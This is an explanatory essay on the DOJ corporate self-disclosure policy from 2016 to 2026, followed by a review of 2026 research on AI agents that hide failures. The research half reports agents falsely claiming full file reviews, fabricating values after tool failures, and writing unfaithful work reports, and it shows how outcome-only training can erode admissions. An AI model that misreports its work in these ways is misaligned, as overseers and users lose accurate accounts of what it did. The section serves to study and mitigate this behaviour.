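In August 2024 the Criminal Division began paying rewards to whistleblowers who reported certain kinds of corporate crime, including some foreign bribery and health care fraud. Under the company policy then in force, an employee's threat to go to the government could disqualify the company from a declination, because the misconduct was about to come out anyway. The division therefore added an exception when it launched the rewards. A company can still qualify if it reports within 120 days of receiving an employee's internal complaint, even if the employee goes to prosecutors first.

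Suppose a saleswoman tells the equipment maker's compliance office about the bribes on 1 March and writes to the Justice Department on 10 March. The company can still obtain a declination if it reports by 29 June and meets the other conditions. If she writes only to the Justice Department, the exception doesn't apply, and a later report by the company may count as a near miss at best.

The exception gives companies a reason to take internal complaints seriously and investigate them quickly. It also avoids a problem that remains in antitrust leniency, where an employee's report to the Antitrust Division ends the company's chance of guaranteed immunity. JD Supra's *One Policy For All* lists the 120-day window among the features companies must watch under the 2026 policy.

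### Aggravating circumstances

Under the May 2025 text, a company can lose the guarantee that it won't be charged if the offence was serious, the misconduct was egregious or widespread within the company, the harm was severe, or the company has a relevant criminal record. Prosecutors may still decline to charge it after weighing these aggravating circumstances against its cooperation and its efforts to fix the problem.

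Under the original 2016 policy, aggravating circumstances kept General Cable from getting a declination. The company reported bribery voluntarily and on time, cooperated fully and took extensive steps to prevent a repeat. But senior executives had knowingly failed to control payments to third parties, which led to illegal payments in at least five countries over ten years and more than $50 million in profit. Prosecutors gave the company a non-prosecution agreement and halved its fine.

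Until November 2024, a significant profit from the crime could also count against a company. The department removed this factor because a company often doesn't know early on how much it earned, and might delay reporting for fear that the sum was large. A company that receives a declination still has to give up the profit, whatever its size.

The 2026 policy changed how a company's criminal record counts. Under the 2025 version, only similar misconduct by the same entity counted, and only if the case was resolved within the previous five years. Andrews and colleagues at the law firm White & Case read the new version as covering any criminal case resolved within five years, and similar misconduct at any time. Lawyers at Covington also read it as setting no time limit for similar misconduct, but they don't describe the five-year rule as covering unrelated crimes.

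The difference would matter if the equipment maker had settled a customs fraud case three years earlier. That settlement would be an aggravating circumstance in the bribery case under White & Case's reading, but might not be under Covington's. A bribery case from twelve years ago would count under both readings, though it would not have counted under the 2025 policy.

| | May 2025 policy | March 2026 policy |
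|---|---|---|
| Scope | Criminal Division | All corporate crime except antitrust |
| Near-miss discount | 75 percent | 50 to 75 percent |
| Criminal record that counts | Similar misconduct, last five years | Similar misconduct at any time, and possibly any crime in the last five years |
| Report only to a regulator or state | No express provision | May qualify if made in good faith |

The department also now considers a company's size, sophistication and finances when it judges how well the company cooperated. This should help smaller companies, which may not be able to pay for a worldwide search of their files.

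### From the 2016 pilot to the 2026 policy

For decades, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the US law against bribing foreign officials, had no formal disclosure policy. Companies that reported foreign bribery could only hope for leniency, and their lawyers had to guess from published settlements how much they might get.

In April 2016 the Criminal Division began a one-year pilot programme for Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) cases. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Division Launches New FCPA Pilot Program* (2016), a company that reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem could have its fine cut by up to half, and prosecutors would consider a declination, which is a decision not to prosecute. The first declinations under the pilot, for Akamai and Nortek, came that June. The department made the programme permanent in November 2017 and extended it to the whole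 Criminal Division in 2018.

| Version | Declination for a company that meets the conditions | Discount for a self-reporter that still faces a fine | Largest discount for a company that did not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Considered | Up to 50 percent | 25 percent |
| January 2023 | Presumed | Up to 75 percent | 50 percent |
| May 2025 | Promised | 75 percent for near misses | 50 percent |
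| March 2026 | Promised | 50 to 75 percent for near misses | Left to prosecutors |

In its November 2024 post, the department said the 2023 changes had helped to widen the gap between how it treats companies that behave well and those that don't. But the maximum discounts on fines for companies that report and companies that don't both rose by 25 percentage points, so the gap between them stayed the same. The equipment maker's lowest possible fine fell from $20 million to $10 million if it had reported, and from $30 million to $20 million if it had not, a difference of $10 million both before and after the changes.

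The 2023 version of the policy let companies with aggravating circumstances qualify for a declination (a decision not to prosecute), but only if they reported "immediately" and provided "extraordinary" cooperation. It defined neither word. The 2025 version dropped these requirements and promised a declination where there were no aggravating circumstances. A predictable outcome makes self-reporting more attractive, as it did when antitrust leniency became automatic in 1993.

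### When it pays to stay silent

Even a guaranteed declination costs the equipment maker its $20 million profit. If it stays silent and prosecutors catch it, it can still cooperate and might get the 50 percent discount, for a total of $40 million. With that discount available, reporting saves money on average only if the chance of being caught is above 50 percent. Under the 2016 terms, the discount after being caught was at most 25 percent, so the company would have paid at least $50 million, and a chance above 40 percent would have been enough to make reporting cheaper.

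The department made it less risky for companies to stay silent by being more lenient with those that cooperated after they were caught. It had a reason to be lenient, since a company with nothing to gain would be less willing to hand over evidence. But Andrews and colleagues note that no company that failed to make a voluntary and timely disclosure of foreign bribery received the full 50 percent reduction under the 2023 policy.

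Other costs make silence even more attractive. If cooperating with an investigation costs $5 million, the total cost is $25 million for a company that reports itself and $45 million for one that gets caught, so reporting is cheaper only if the probability of detection exceeds about 56 percent. Publicity and lawsuits from shareholders or competitors could raise that threshold further. A company can also stop the bribery, dismiss those responsible and improve its controls without telling anyone, which leaves it better prepared if prosecutors later investigate.

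Steptoe's *Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision* argues that whether a company should report itself depends on the cost of an investigation, the chance that the particular violation will be detected, and how fast that chance is changing. For foreign bribery, the chance of detection may recently have fallen. Tonolli (2026), in *Takeaways From The DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year In Review*, reports that in 2025 the Fraud Section narrowed its focus on foreign bribery and cut the number of staff who enforce the law against it. Whistleblower rewards, however, raise the chance of detection by making employees more likely to talk. If enforcement weakens enough, companies could report less even though the department now offers them better terms.

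### Are more companies reporting?

The department has released some figures on disclosures, but not regularly. In November 2017, deputy attorney general Rod Rosenstein said that companies had made 22 voluntary disclosures of foreign bribery in the pilot's first year, up from 13 the year before, according to Akin Gump's *DOJ Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein Announces FCPA Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Allen & Overy's *DOJ’s New FCPA Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports that he also said the department received 30 disclosures over the pilot's full eighteen months, up from 18 in the previous eighteen.

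Companies made 22 disclosures in the pilot's first twelve months, or an average of 11 every six months, and, by subtraction, 8 in the next six. That was still above the level before the pilot, about 6 every six months, but some of the initial increase may have come from companies that had been waiting to see what the department would offer.

These numbers are also small enough that the increase could be due to chance. If disclosures arrived independently and at the same underlying rate throughout the three years, a split at least as uneven as 18 and 30 would occur about one time in nine. The increase is therefore only weak evidence that the pilot had an effect.

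Besides the pilot's terms, two other changes could have led more companies to report themselves. Akin Gump notes that in February 2016, two months before the pilot, the head of the Fraud Section said it would try to finish investigations within a year of a company's disclosure. The department also resolved 18 foreign bribery cases in the pilot's first year, up from seven the year before, according to Ropes & Gray's *Evaluating FCPA Pilot Program* (2017). Companies that saw more cases in the news may have decided they were more likely to be caught.

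In March 2024 Nicole Argentieri, then acting head of the Criminal Division, said the division had received nearly twice as many disclosures in 2023 as in 2021. The quotation in JD Supra does not include the totals, so the number could have risen from 10 to 20 or from 50 to 100. The comparison also skips 2022, so most of the increase could have come before the more generous terms of January 2023. The pandemic may also have held down disclosures in 2021 by making it harder for companies to send investigators abroad.

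Argentieri described the department's published declinations as "just a fraction of the self-reports we are getting", according to The Trusted Professional. The unit that handles foreign bribery published none in 2021 and only two each in 2022 and 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Releases 2023 Fraud Section Year in Review* (2024). The whole Criminal Division published only three in 2023, according to Mintz's *Another Declination from DOJ’s Criminal Division* (2024).

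A count of declinations is a poor measure of how many companies report. An investigation can last for years, so a declination in 2023 may follow a report from 2020. A report may also lead to no declination, because the conduct turns out not to be a crime or the company is fined instead. And the number can rise because prosecutors have become more lenient, even if no more companies come forward.

The first declination under the 2026 policy went to a company called Balt. *DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that this was a foreign bribery case handled by the Fraud Section, where Balt could have sought a declination under the earlier policies too. The case therefore doesn't show whether the new policy is attracting reports to the parts of the department that used to offer less for self-reporting.

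The March 2026 changes could provide the comparison group that the earlier figures lack, because they gave new benefits to companies that reported environmental or national security crimes but barely altered the Criminal Division's terms. If, for example, reports to the environmental prosecutors rose from 10 a year to 20 while reports to the Criminal Division stayed at 30, the better terms would be a more likely explanation than a general change in companies' attitudes, which would probably have affected both. No one can make this comparison unless the department publishes the number of disclosures to each office. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the department has not released specific data on how many investigations begin with a disclosure or whether the rate has changed over ten years.

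### Evidence from environmental disclosures

Researchers have had better data on the Audit Policy, the EPA's discount for self-reported environmental violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel assembled a dataset of disclosures under the policy to study which facilities came forward. Unlike a national total, this dataset let them compare reporting by facilities that had recently faced enforcement with reporting by those that had not.

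They found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them or if the facilities had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the simple reporting condition, since enforcement raises the expected penalty for staying silent and immunity lowers the penalty for reporting.

The link with enforcement could have another cause. Regulators often inspect facilities that they suspect of breaking the rules, and a facility with more violations has more to disclose. An inspection may also alert managers to a problem they had not noticed, so they would report more even if their fear of punishment hadn't changed. The study still gives the Justice Department a reason not to rely on discounts alone while reducing the number of people who look for crimes.

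Toffel and Short's 2011 study found that facilities that reported their own violations improved their compliance and environmental performance. It also found that regulators treated voluntary disclosure as a sign that a facility was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. Toffel and Short concluded that the improvement justified this lighter scrutiny.

Lighter scrutiny makes later compliance harder to measure. Suppose a facility commits ten violations a year and each inspection finds two of them. If regulators cut its inspections from three a year to one, recorded violations fall from six to two although its behaviour hasn't changed. A researcher has to adjust for the number of inspections or use another measure. The facilities' environmental performance improved along with their regulatory record, which suggests that the better record wasn't only a result of fewer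 inspections. But researchers can't credit the improvement to the reduced fine alone, because managers who had already decided to clean up might be especially willing to report.

The first study suggests that enforcement encourages disclosure, and the second suggests that companies often behave better after disclosing. Neither compares the total number of violations with and without the discount. Environmental violations also differ from bribery, because a missing permit can be an oversight, while someone at the company usually knows that a bribe is a crime.

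### Does the policy let serious offenders off cheaply?

Critics argue the department is already too lenient with companies. In testimony to the Senate for the consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2023) said federal prosecutors too often "bend over backwards to protect corporate criminals" from the law's full consequences. He saw leniency towards repeat offenders as a significant symptom.

The Proterial case supports the objection. In April 2024, the department declined to prosecute the company, formerly Hitachi Cable America, for fraud, although it had found evidence that the company misled customers from 2006 to 2022 about whether its motorcycle brake hoses met federal safety standards.

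The Justice Department says that companies that report themselves do not keep what they earned from the crime. Leslie Caldwell, who then headed the Criminal Division, made this point about two private companies that the department had declined to prosecute under its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) pilot program. Corporate Crime Reporter covered her remarks in *Caldwell Says FCPA Pilot Program Leading to Uptick in Voluntary Disclosures*. The department published its decisions not to prosecute partly to show the public that the companies had to surrender those profits.

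Requiring companies to give up the profit keeps them from using the policy to make money from crime. If the equipment maker paid bribes and then reported them, it would gain nothing and would still have to pay its lawyers. But giving up the profit only returns the company to where it started, and a deterrent normally has to leave an offender worse off.

If the company has a 70 percent chance of being caught and would then pay $40 million, its expected payment is $28 million. Without the policy, the $20 million it earned from the bribes would leave it $8 million worse off on average, so it would have a reason to obey the law. With a declination available, it could pay $20 million by reporting itself and break even, apart from the cost of the investigation. The policy therefore weakens deterrence for companies that are likely to be caught. If the chance of being caught were 30 percent, the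 expected payment would be $12 million, so the bribes would be profitable with or without the policy and the company would have no reason to report.

Under the rule on imminent threats, a company that keeps the profit while it feels safe and reports only when an investigation is near would not qualify for a declination. This limits how far companies can exploit the policy, but less so if they can sense danger before prosecutors would call the threat imminent.

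The department's other answer is that individuals commit corporate crimes, and that companies' disclosures help it prosecute them. In its November 2024 post, it called individual accountability its "number one goal" and said that prompt reports help it preserve evidence of misconduct it might never have discovered. It also argued that the cost of a company's fine falls on shareholders, who often had no part in the crime. A salesman may be more reluctant to pay a bribe if he expects his employer to give his messages to prosecutors than if he expects it to pay a fine.

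This answer depends on how often a disclosure leads to charges against the people responsible. In 2022, the Fraud Section charged 280 individuals, reached seven corporate resolutions and announced two declinations, according to *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Lisa H. Miller Delivers Remarks*. Those totals do not separate the people prosecutors found through a company's own report from those they would have charged anyway.

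## What happens to failure reports when training rewards only task success?

Nobody can count the bribes that companies never report, but an AI agent's work usually leaves a record. The software that runs the agent can log every file the agent opens, every command it runs and every result it receives. Researchers can compare the agent's final report with that log and count both the failures it admitted and those it concealed.

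### How often agents conceal failure

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job involved a set of files small enough for the agent to read in full. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. By this lenient measure, agents left at least one file uncovered in 774 of 1,140 runs.

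The agent admitted the gap in 152 of those incomplete reviews, said nothing about it in 213, and claimed to have covered everything in 409. Smyth and colleagues count both silence and false claims as misleading, which gives a rate of 80.4 percent. Counting only explicit false claims would give 52.8 percent.

They tested twelve models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (luna, terra and sol), Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The misleading share ranged from 59 percent for Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

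Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. The 80 percent figure applies to demanding jobs, because smaller and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

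An agent can also conceal that a tool has failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (*Fabrication After Tool Failure*, 2026) asked a model for facts it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made every tool return something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value the tool's output could not support without saying so, or if it gave a made-up reason for refusing, such as not being allowed to see balances.

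Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older than the models in the file reviews. It was dishonest in 10.17 percent of cases under a neutral prompt and 14.10 percent under a prompt that told it to base its answer on the tool's output. Under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the rate was 24.67 percent, though the researchers measured that rate differently.

Much of this dishonesty may have occurred because the model failed to notice the problem. When the tool returned an error message, the model was dishonest in at most about 1 percent of cases. When the tool marked the call as successful but blacked out the value, the rate reached 45 percent under the second prompt. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer cut the overall rate under that prompt from 14.10 to 0.87 percent.

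However, an error message doesn't always prevent a false report. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models a failed tool call and found false claims of success in 22.8 percent of the responses. In the first three models they tested, the false claims were concentrated in prompts that demanded a definite choice or asked the model to hide the failure. The rate was close to zero under neutral prompts.

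Both of those experiments used artificial failures. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers working on public software projects. The researchers labelled a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradicted it or if it went beyond what those records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. By this standard, 162 reports (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

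In a separate set of cases, Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done", leaving the developer's request unfinished. But an unfaithful claim can also be a wrong count or a mistaken technical explanation, so not all 162 reports concealed a failure. The researchers also give one rate for the whole sample, not a separate rate for each model that wrote the reports.

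These percentages are shares of different things, so they cannot be ranked. In the first study, 55 percent of all runs, including those with complete reviews, produced misleading reports. The 37 percent is a share of all reports, including those on work that went well.

None of these studies trained a model, so they cannot establish why agents conceal failures. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of success. If a grader sees only an agent's summary of its work, an agent that admits a gap could score lower than one that claims to have finished. They note that OpenAI blamed graders of this kind for false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions.

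### Twenty retrainings of one model

A model gains no reward by hiding a failure if the grader cannot be fooled. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to admissions of failure in that case, using an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The model must reach a target number using each of four given numbers exactly once. For example, with 3, 5, 18 and 19 and a target of 10, one solution is 19 − 18 ÷ (5 − 3).

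A model that doesn't find a solution can end its attempt in three ways. It can admit failure by writing that it found no exact solution. It can give a wrong answer without comment. Or it can falsely claim success, for example by saying that 18 − 5 − 3 makes 10 when it has left out the 19.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, to imitate 865 correct solutions and 135 honest failure reports. On a set of test problems, the resulting model admitted 67.7% of its failures, a share called its disclosure rate.

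They then trained it with an outcome-only reward. A program checked whether each expression was correct, and nothing the model wrote about its success or failure affected the score. Training lasted 300 steps, with eight attempts at each of four problems in every step. The researchers ran this training 20 times from the same starting model, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the problems and the randomness in what the model writes.

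The 20 models ended up about equally good at the puzzle, solving between 34.0% and 49.0% of the test attempts, but the share of failures they disclosed ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. A developer who compared the models only on solve rate would have had no warning of this difference.

The average disclosure rate was 0.628, slightly below the starting model's 0.677. Ten models disclosed a larger share of their failures than the starting model, and ten disclosed a smaller share. Training therefore made honest reporting unpredictable but did not steadily reduce it over those 300 steps.

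The choice of test problems did not create the differences in disclosure between models. The researchers had picked 20 problems on which the starting model failed and said so, but disclosure varied just as widely on 80 others. The counting method matters somewhat more. A program counted admissions by looking for phrases such as "unable to find", and a broader definition narrowed the differences but left them large.

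Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, and with a second task in which the model must find the shortest path through a grid.

| Model and task | Retrainings | Disclosure rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 20 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.340–0.490 |
| OLMo-2-1B, arithmetic | 20 | 0.072–0.903 | 0.375–0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.000–0.986 | 0.460–0.610 |
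| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 19 | 0.000–0.770 | 0.150–0.561 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, arithmetic | 8 | 0.056–0.628 | 0.302–0.619 |

The researchers did not first train the 32-billion-parameter model to report failures. They asked for the reports in the prompt, and disclosure still varied widely. The solve rate also varied considerably in the two larger models, so their results are weaker evidence that disclosure is less stable than skill. Small tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same wide variation in disclosure.

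Longer training may make models less honest. When the researchers continued three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 600 steps, the final disclosure rates were 0.039, zero and zero. At 600 steps, the rates in five runs of the 7-billion-parameter model ranged from zero to 0.918. These are too few runs to establish a trend, but they give reason not to assume that the average would stay near its starting level.

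The evidence comes from small models and mostly from arithmetic and path-finding, where a program can check every answer and a model can admit failure in one sentence. An agent that reviews a code repository writes a long report with many separate claims, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the concealment in the file reviews came from outcome-only reward.

### Why the same training gives different results

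Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Feng and colleagues kept the random seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of attempts for processing, which would have made no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six ways of dividing the batch, the disclosure rate ranged from 0.186 to 0.848. When the researchers repeated a run with the same settings, they got an identical model.

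The models can also diverge late in training. The researchers continued training ten times from one copy saved at step 150, varying only the randomness in later attempts. By step 300, disclosure rates ranged from 0.112 to 0.880. This was the widest spread among eight such tests, and most of the others were much narrower.

Such small differences can grow because the model learns from its own attempts. If chance makes admissions slightly rarer in one run, the model's next attempts contain fewer of them, and it then trains on those attempts. Training tends to correct wrong expressions because they lower the reward, but it doesn't restore missing admissions because leaving them out has no effect on the reward.

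The researchers tested this explanation with a phrase unrelated to failure. They put "Thanks for the question." into a random half of the starting examples, and across 20 retrainings the models used it in 0 to 90 percent of their responses. Then they tied the phrase to a rule, with a marker in each prompt indicating whether to include it. After 300 steps, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly, although the phrase still did not affect the reward.

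A behaviour can therefore survive outcome-only training if the earlier examples make clear when it should occur. Admitting failure is harder than following a marker in the prompt, because the model has to detect on its own that its answer is wrong.

A model may not admit a failure even when it has evidence that its answer is wrong. In one test, the researchers cut off failed attempts where an admission could begin and inserted a paragraph break, which was how admissions had started in the training examples. The average admission rate rose from 0.71 to 0.83, and the spread between models fell by more than half. Adding a message that the answer was incorrect did not reliably raise the rate further. The paragraph break is specific to this training format, but the result suggests that some models failed to admit errors for reasons other than a lack of evidence.

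### How a low score reaches the admission

When training rewards only task success, admitted and concealed failures both score zero, so admitting a failure does not reduce the penalty. This kind of training can still discourage admissions, because the algorithm applies one score to everything the model wrote in an attempt, including any admission.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a puzzle and solves it in three. The three correct attempts receive a reward of 1 and the five failures receive 0, for an average of 0.375. The algorithm subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves 0.625 for a correct attempt and −0.375 for a failure. It then makes every word in the correct attempts more likely and every word in the failed ones less likely.

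If a failed attempt ends with "No exact solution turned up", those words receive −0.375 along with the bad arithmetic. They did not cause the failure, but the algorithm cannot distinguish them from the steps that did. Correct attempts rarely contain an admission, so rewards for success are unlikely to offset this penalty.

A false claim of success also receives −0.375. But claims of success appear in correct attempts too, where they receive 0.625. Suppose the three correct attempts and two of the failures end with a claim of success, and the other three failures end with an admission. The claims of success then receive a total of 3 × 0.625 − 2 × 0.375, or 1.125, and the admissions receive −1.125. If a model learned to use the same ending whether or not it had solved the puzzle, training would push it towards claiming success, even though the checker never marked a wrong answer as correct.

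If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the average, so the algorithm does not change the model. Training discourages admissions of failure only when some attempts succeed and others fail. Feng and colleagues examined 517 groups with mixed results, and the score counted against admissions in every one.

To find out how much this matters, they applied the low score to every part of a failed attempt except the words of the admission. In a pilot with three matched pairs of training runs, this raised disclosure in every pair, by 0.19 on average. The result suggests that penalizing an admission for the failure it reports can reduce honest reporting.

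Larger experiments did not confirm the effect. In two follow-ups with 15 and 20 pairs on the arithmetic task, disclosure rose by about 0.05, which could have been chance. It hardly changed in 20 pairs on the path-finding task. Shielding also did not reliably make the models more alike. The researchers also tried removing the negative score from failed attempts altogether, but the differences between runs remained and the solve rate fell by about 6 percentage points.

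Admissions therefore do score low, but that doesn't explain why one retraining produced a candid model and another produced a secretive one. A developer who corrected only how blame is assigned could still get either kind of model.

### Keeping the model near its starting behaviour

A developer could reward honest reports directly, but this requires a reliable way to score them and a model that still writes them. In their programming experiments, Feng and colleagues found that a reward could not bring back a report that the model had stopped writing, because training can only reinforce what appears in the model's attempts.

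They also tried reference anchoring. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference. Whenever the model in training gives a properly formatted but wrong answer, the algorithm compares the probabilities that the two models give to each word in the attempt, and adds a penalty that grows as those probabilities move apart. This penalty doesn't apply to correct attempts.

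For each word, the penalty is proportional to

*e*<sup>*r*</sup> − *r* − 1

where *r* is the natural logarithm of the reference's probability divided by the trained model's probability. If both models give a word a probability of 0.5, then *r* is zero and so is the penalty. If the trained model's probability has fallen to 0.25, the penalty is about 0.3. If it has fallen to 0.05, the penalty is about 6.7, so the algorithm resists a large drift much more strongly than a small one.

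| Model and task | Pairs of runs | Spread in disclosure, compared with no anchoring | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 20 | 47 percent | −6.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 30 percent | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 19 | 32 percent | +6.9 points |

Anchoring made disclosure much more consistent in all three settings, but it also made the small model solve fewer problems. Some of the consistency came from slower learning. Halfway through training without anchoring, the small model had a similar solve rate to the anchored one, and the spread in disclosure was about a quarter lower than at the end. The spread was even lower in the anchored runs.

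With anchoring, the larger model became more honest and slightly better at the puzzle. False claims of success fell from 27 to 14 percent of its failures, and silent wrong answers fell from 21 to 2 percent. Feng and colleagues tested only one model of that size on one task, so they do not conclude that larger models avoid the loss in performance.

The drop in solve rate would be easier to avoid if the developer could anchor only the admission and leave the reasoning free to change. The researchers tried anchoring just the end of each failed attempt, or a short stretch around the point where a report would begin, and found no reliable gain in consistency. Anchoring only the failed reasoning worked about as well as anchoring the whole attempt, and reduced the solve rate by about as much. The model also has to change that reasoning to solve more problems, which may be why consistency and skill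 are hard to improve together.

Timing may also matter. In runs that used anchoring for the first 150 steps, later disclosure varied about half as much when the researchers kept anchoring on as when they switched it off. When they introduced it only after 150 or more unanchored steps, they could not establish that it helped. Anchoring also preserves whatever the starting model does, so a developer would need to start with a model that already admits its failures.

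## How should an admitted failure be scored against a concealed one?

Anchoring can preserve the admissions a model already makes, but a developer may want to reward them directly. The natural rule is to score an admitted failure above a concealed one, but a developer can't mark down a failure it hasn't detected. If a coding agent breaks a feature that no test covers and reports that everything works, it gets the same reward as an agent whose code works.

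The developer can compare the reward for admitting a failure with the average reward for concealing one, counting both the concealed failures it catches and those it misses. It can also train the agent on some tasks whose true outcome the developer already knows, such as tasks it has made impossible.

### The lowest and highest reward for an admission

An invented example, which comes from no experiment, shows that the reward for an admission has a lower and an upper limit. Suppose an agent has failed at a task. A claim of success pays 1 if nobody challenges it and −*F* if the developer's check catches the failure, which happens with detection probability *q*. On average, the false claim earns

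(1 − *q*) − *qF*

The reward for an admission has to be higher than the expected reward for concealment, or training will tend to make concealment more common. The plant manager compared reporting with silence in the same way, but with fines instead of rewards. If the penalty *F* is 1 and the check catches 20 percent of false claims, the expected reward for concealment is 0.8 − 0.2, so the reward for an admission must be more than 0.6. If the check catches 40 percent, it only has to be more than 0.2.

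The upper limit exists because an agent can admit failure without having tried. Call the reward for an admission *a*, the chance of success *s*, and the cost of trying *c*. The cost might be a deduction for each minute of computing time. An agent that gives up immediately and says so gets *a*. An agent that tries gets 1 if it succeeds and *a* if it fails and admits it, and pays *c* either way. Trying is better when *s* + (1 − *s*)*a* − *c* is greater than *a*, which simplifies to

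*s*(1 − *a*) > *c*

If the agent has a 10 percent chance of success and trying lowers its reward by 0.05, the reward for admitting failure must be below 0.5 for trying to be worthwhile. It must also be high enough to make admitting a failure better than concealing it. With a detection probability of 0.2, that takes a reward above 0.6, so no score meets both conditions. Any score between 0.2 and 0.5 works if the detection probability is 0.4.

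| Detection probability | Penalty if caught | Chance of success | Admission must pay more than | Admission must pay less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 (no score works) |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In general, a workable score exists only if *q*(1 + *F*) is greater than *c*/*s*. To meet this condition, the developer can improve its checks, raise the penalty, reduce the effort an attempt takes, or choose tasks that the agent is more likely to complete. The condition is least likely to hold for hard tasks with weak checks, which are also where an honest report would be most useful.

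Raising the penalty for concealment can backfire if the check makes mistakes. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct work. With a penalty of 4, an agent that has done the job properly and says so earns 0.95 − 0.2, or 0.75, on average. With a penalty of 20, it earns −0.05, so it would do better to report a failure that never happened. Such false admissions make the agent's reports less useful, just as concealment does.

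An agent also often doesn't know whether it has failed. Suppose the detection probability is 0.4, the penalty is 1, and an admission scores 0.45. The agent then does better to report failure whenever it thinks its work is less than about 31 percent likely to be correct. Some of that work will be correct, so some of the admissions will be false. If an admission scores only 0.25, the threshold falls to about 6 percent, and the agent does better to claim success even in many cases where it has probably failed. Both scores fall between the limits, but raising the score for an admission produces more false admissions and fewer false claims of success.

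### When the honest answer needs proof

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied an extreme case in which the reward never penalizes a false claim. They asked language models whether short Python functions were correct. Half were correct, and each of the rest contained one deliberate error, such as a 2 instead of a 1.

A model could answer "correct" without giving evidence. This always earned a fixed reward *b*, even when the function had a bug, because the researchers wanted every bug to represent one that a developer's tests would miss. Or the model could answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program ran the function and a correct version on that input. If the results differed, the model earned *r*, otherwise nothing.

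When a function has a bug, a model that bluffs by calling it correct always earns *b*. A model that honestly reports the bug earns *r* only if its counterexample works, which happens with probability *p*. Training should therefore favour honesty when *pr* is greater than *b*. One of the models tested, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, found a working counterexample in 73.5 percent of its attempts before this training. At that rate, with *b* at 0.3, *r* had to be above about 0.41.

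This differs from rewarding an agent for an admission in two ways. First, the model is rewarded for the honest answer only if it can prove it, so a model that rightly suspects a bug but can't find a counterexample gets no reward. An agent that says "I didn't finish the migration" usually has no such proof. Second, the model is judging somebody else's function, whereas an agent that admits a failure is reporting on its own work.

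The researchers ran most of their tests on a logic puzzle, where they could generate as many problems as needed. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. To prove that it doesn't, the model must list everything that does follow. A claim that the statement follows earns *b* even without a valid proof, so it corresponds to the unproven "correct". A third task, on school mathematics, tested whether models would say "I don't know".

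Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest answer at most 20 percent of the time. Most runs with a ratio below 1 did collapse. The threshold for code is known only roughly, because both code models collapsed at 0.95, were still recovering at 1.25 when training ended, and clearly survived only at 2. Each of these results comes from a single run.

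### Recovery below the threshold

Some puzzle runs ended mostly honest even though bluffing earned slightly more reward at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6 and 48 percent in all four runs, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent by the end of training.

They recovered because the model got better at proving its honest answers. The checker rewarded only valid proofs, so training improved the proofs and also changed how often the model attempted them. The success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio from 0.95 to about 1.06. From then on, honest answers earned more reward than bluffing. The race in the title refers to the model's need to improve before bluffing crowded out its attempts.

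Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation by replacing the checker with a lottery. It rewarded an honest answer with probability equal to the model's original success rate, whether or not the proof was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model gained nothing by improving its proofs. All four lottery runs at 0.95 ended at 1 percent honest or less. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty survived in five of the runs with a checker and two were undecided, while it collapsed in every lottery run.

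The checker's advantage was small. With the same model, every run at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed, and one of two runs at 0.93 survived. A developer could not rely on improvement to make up for a reward that strongly favours bluffing.

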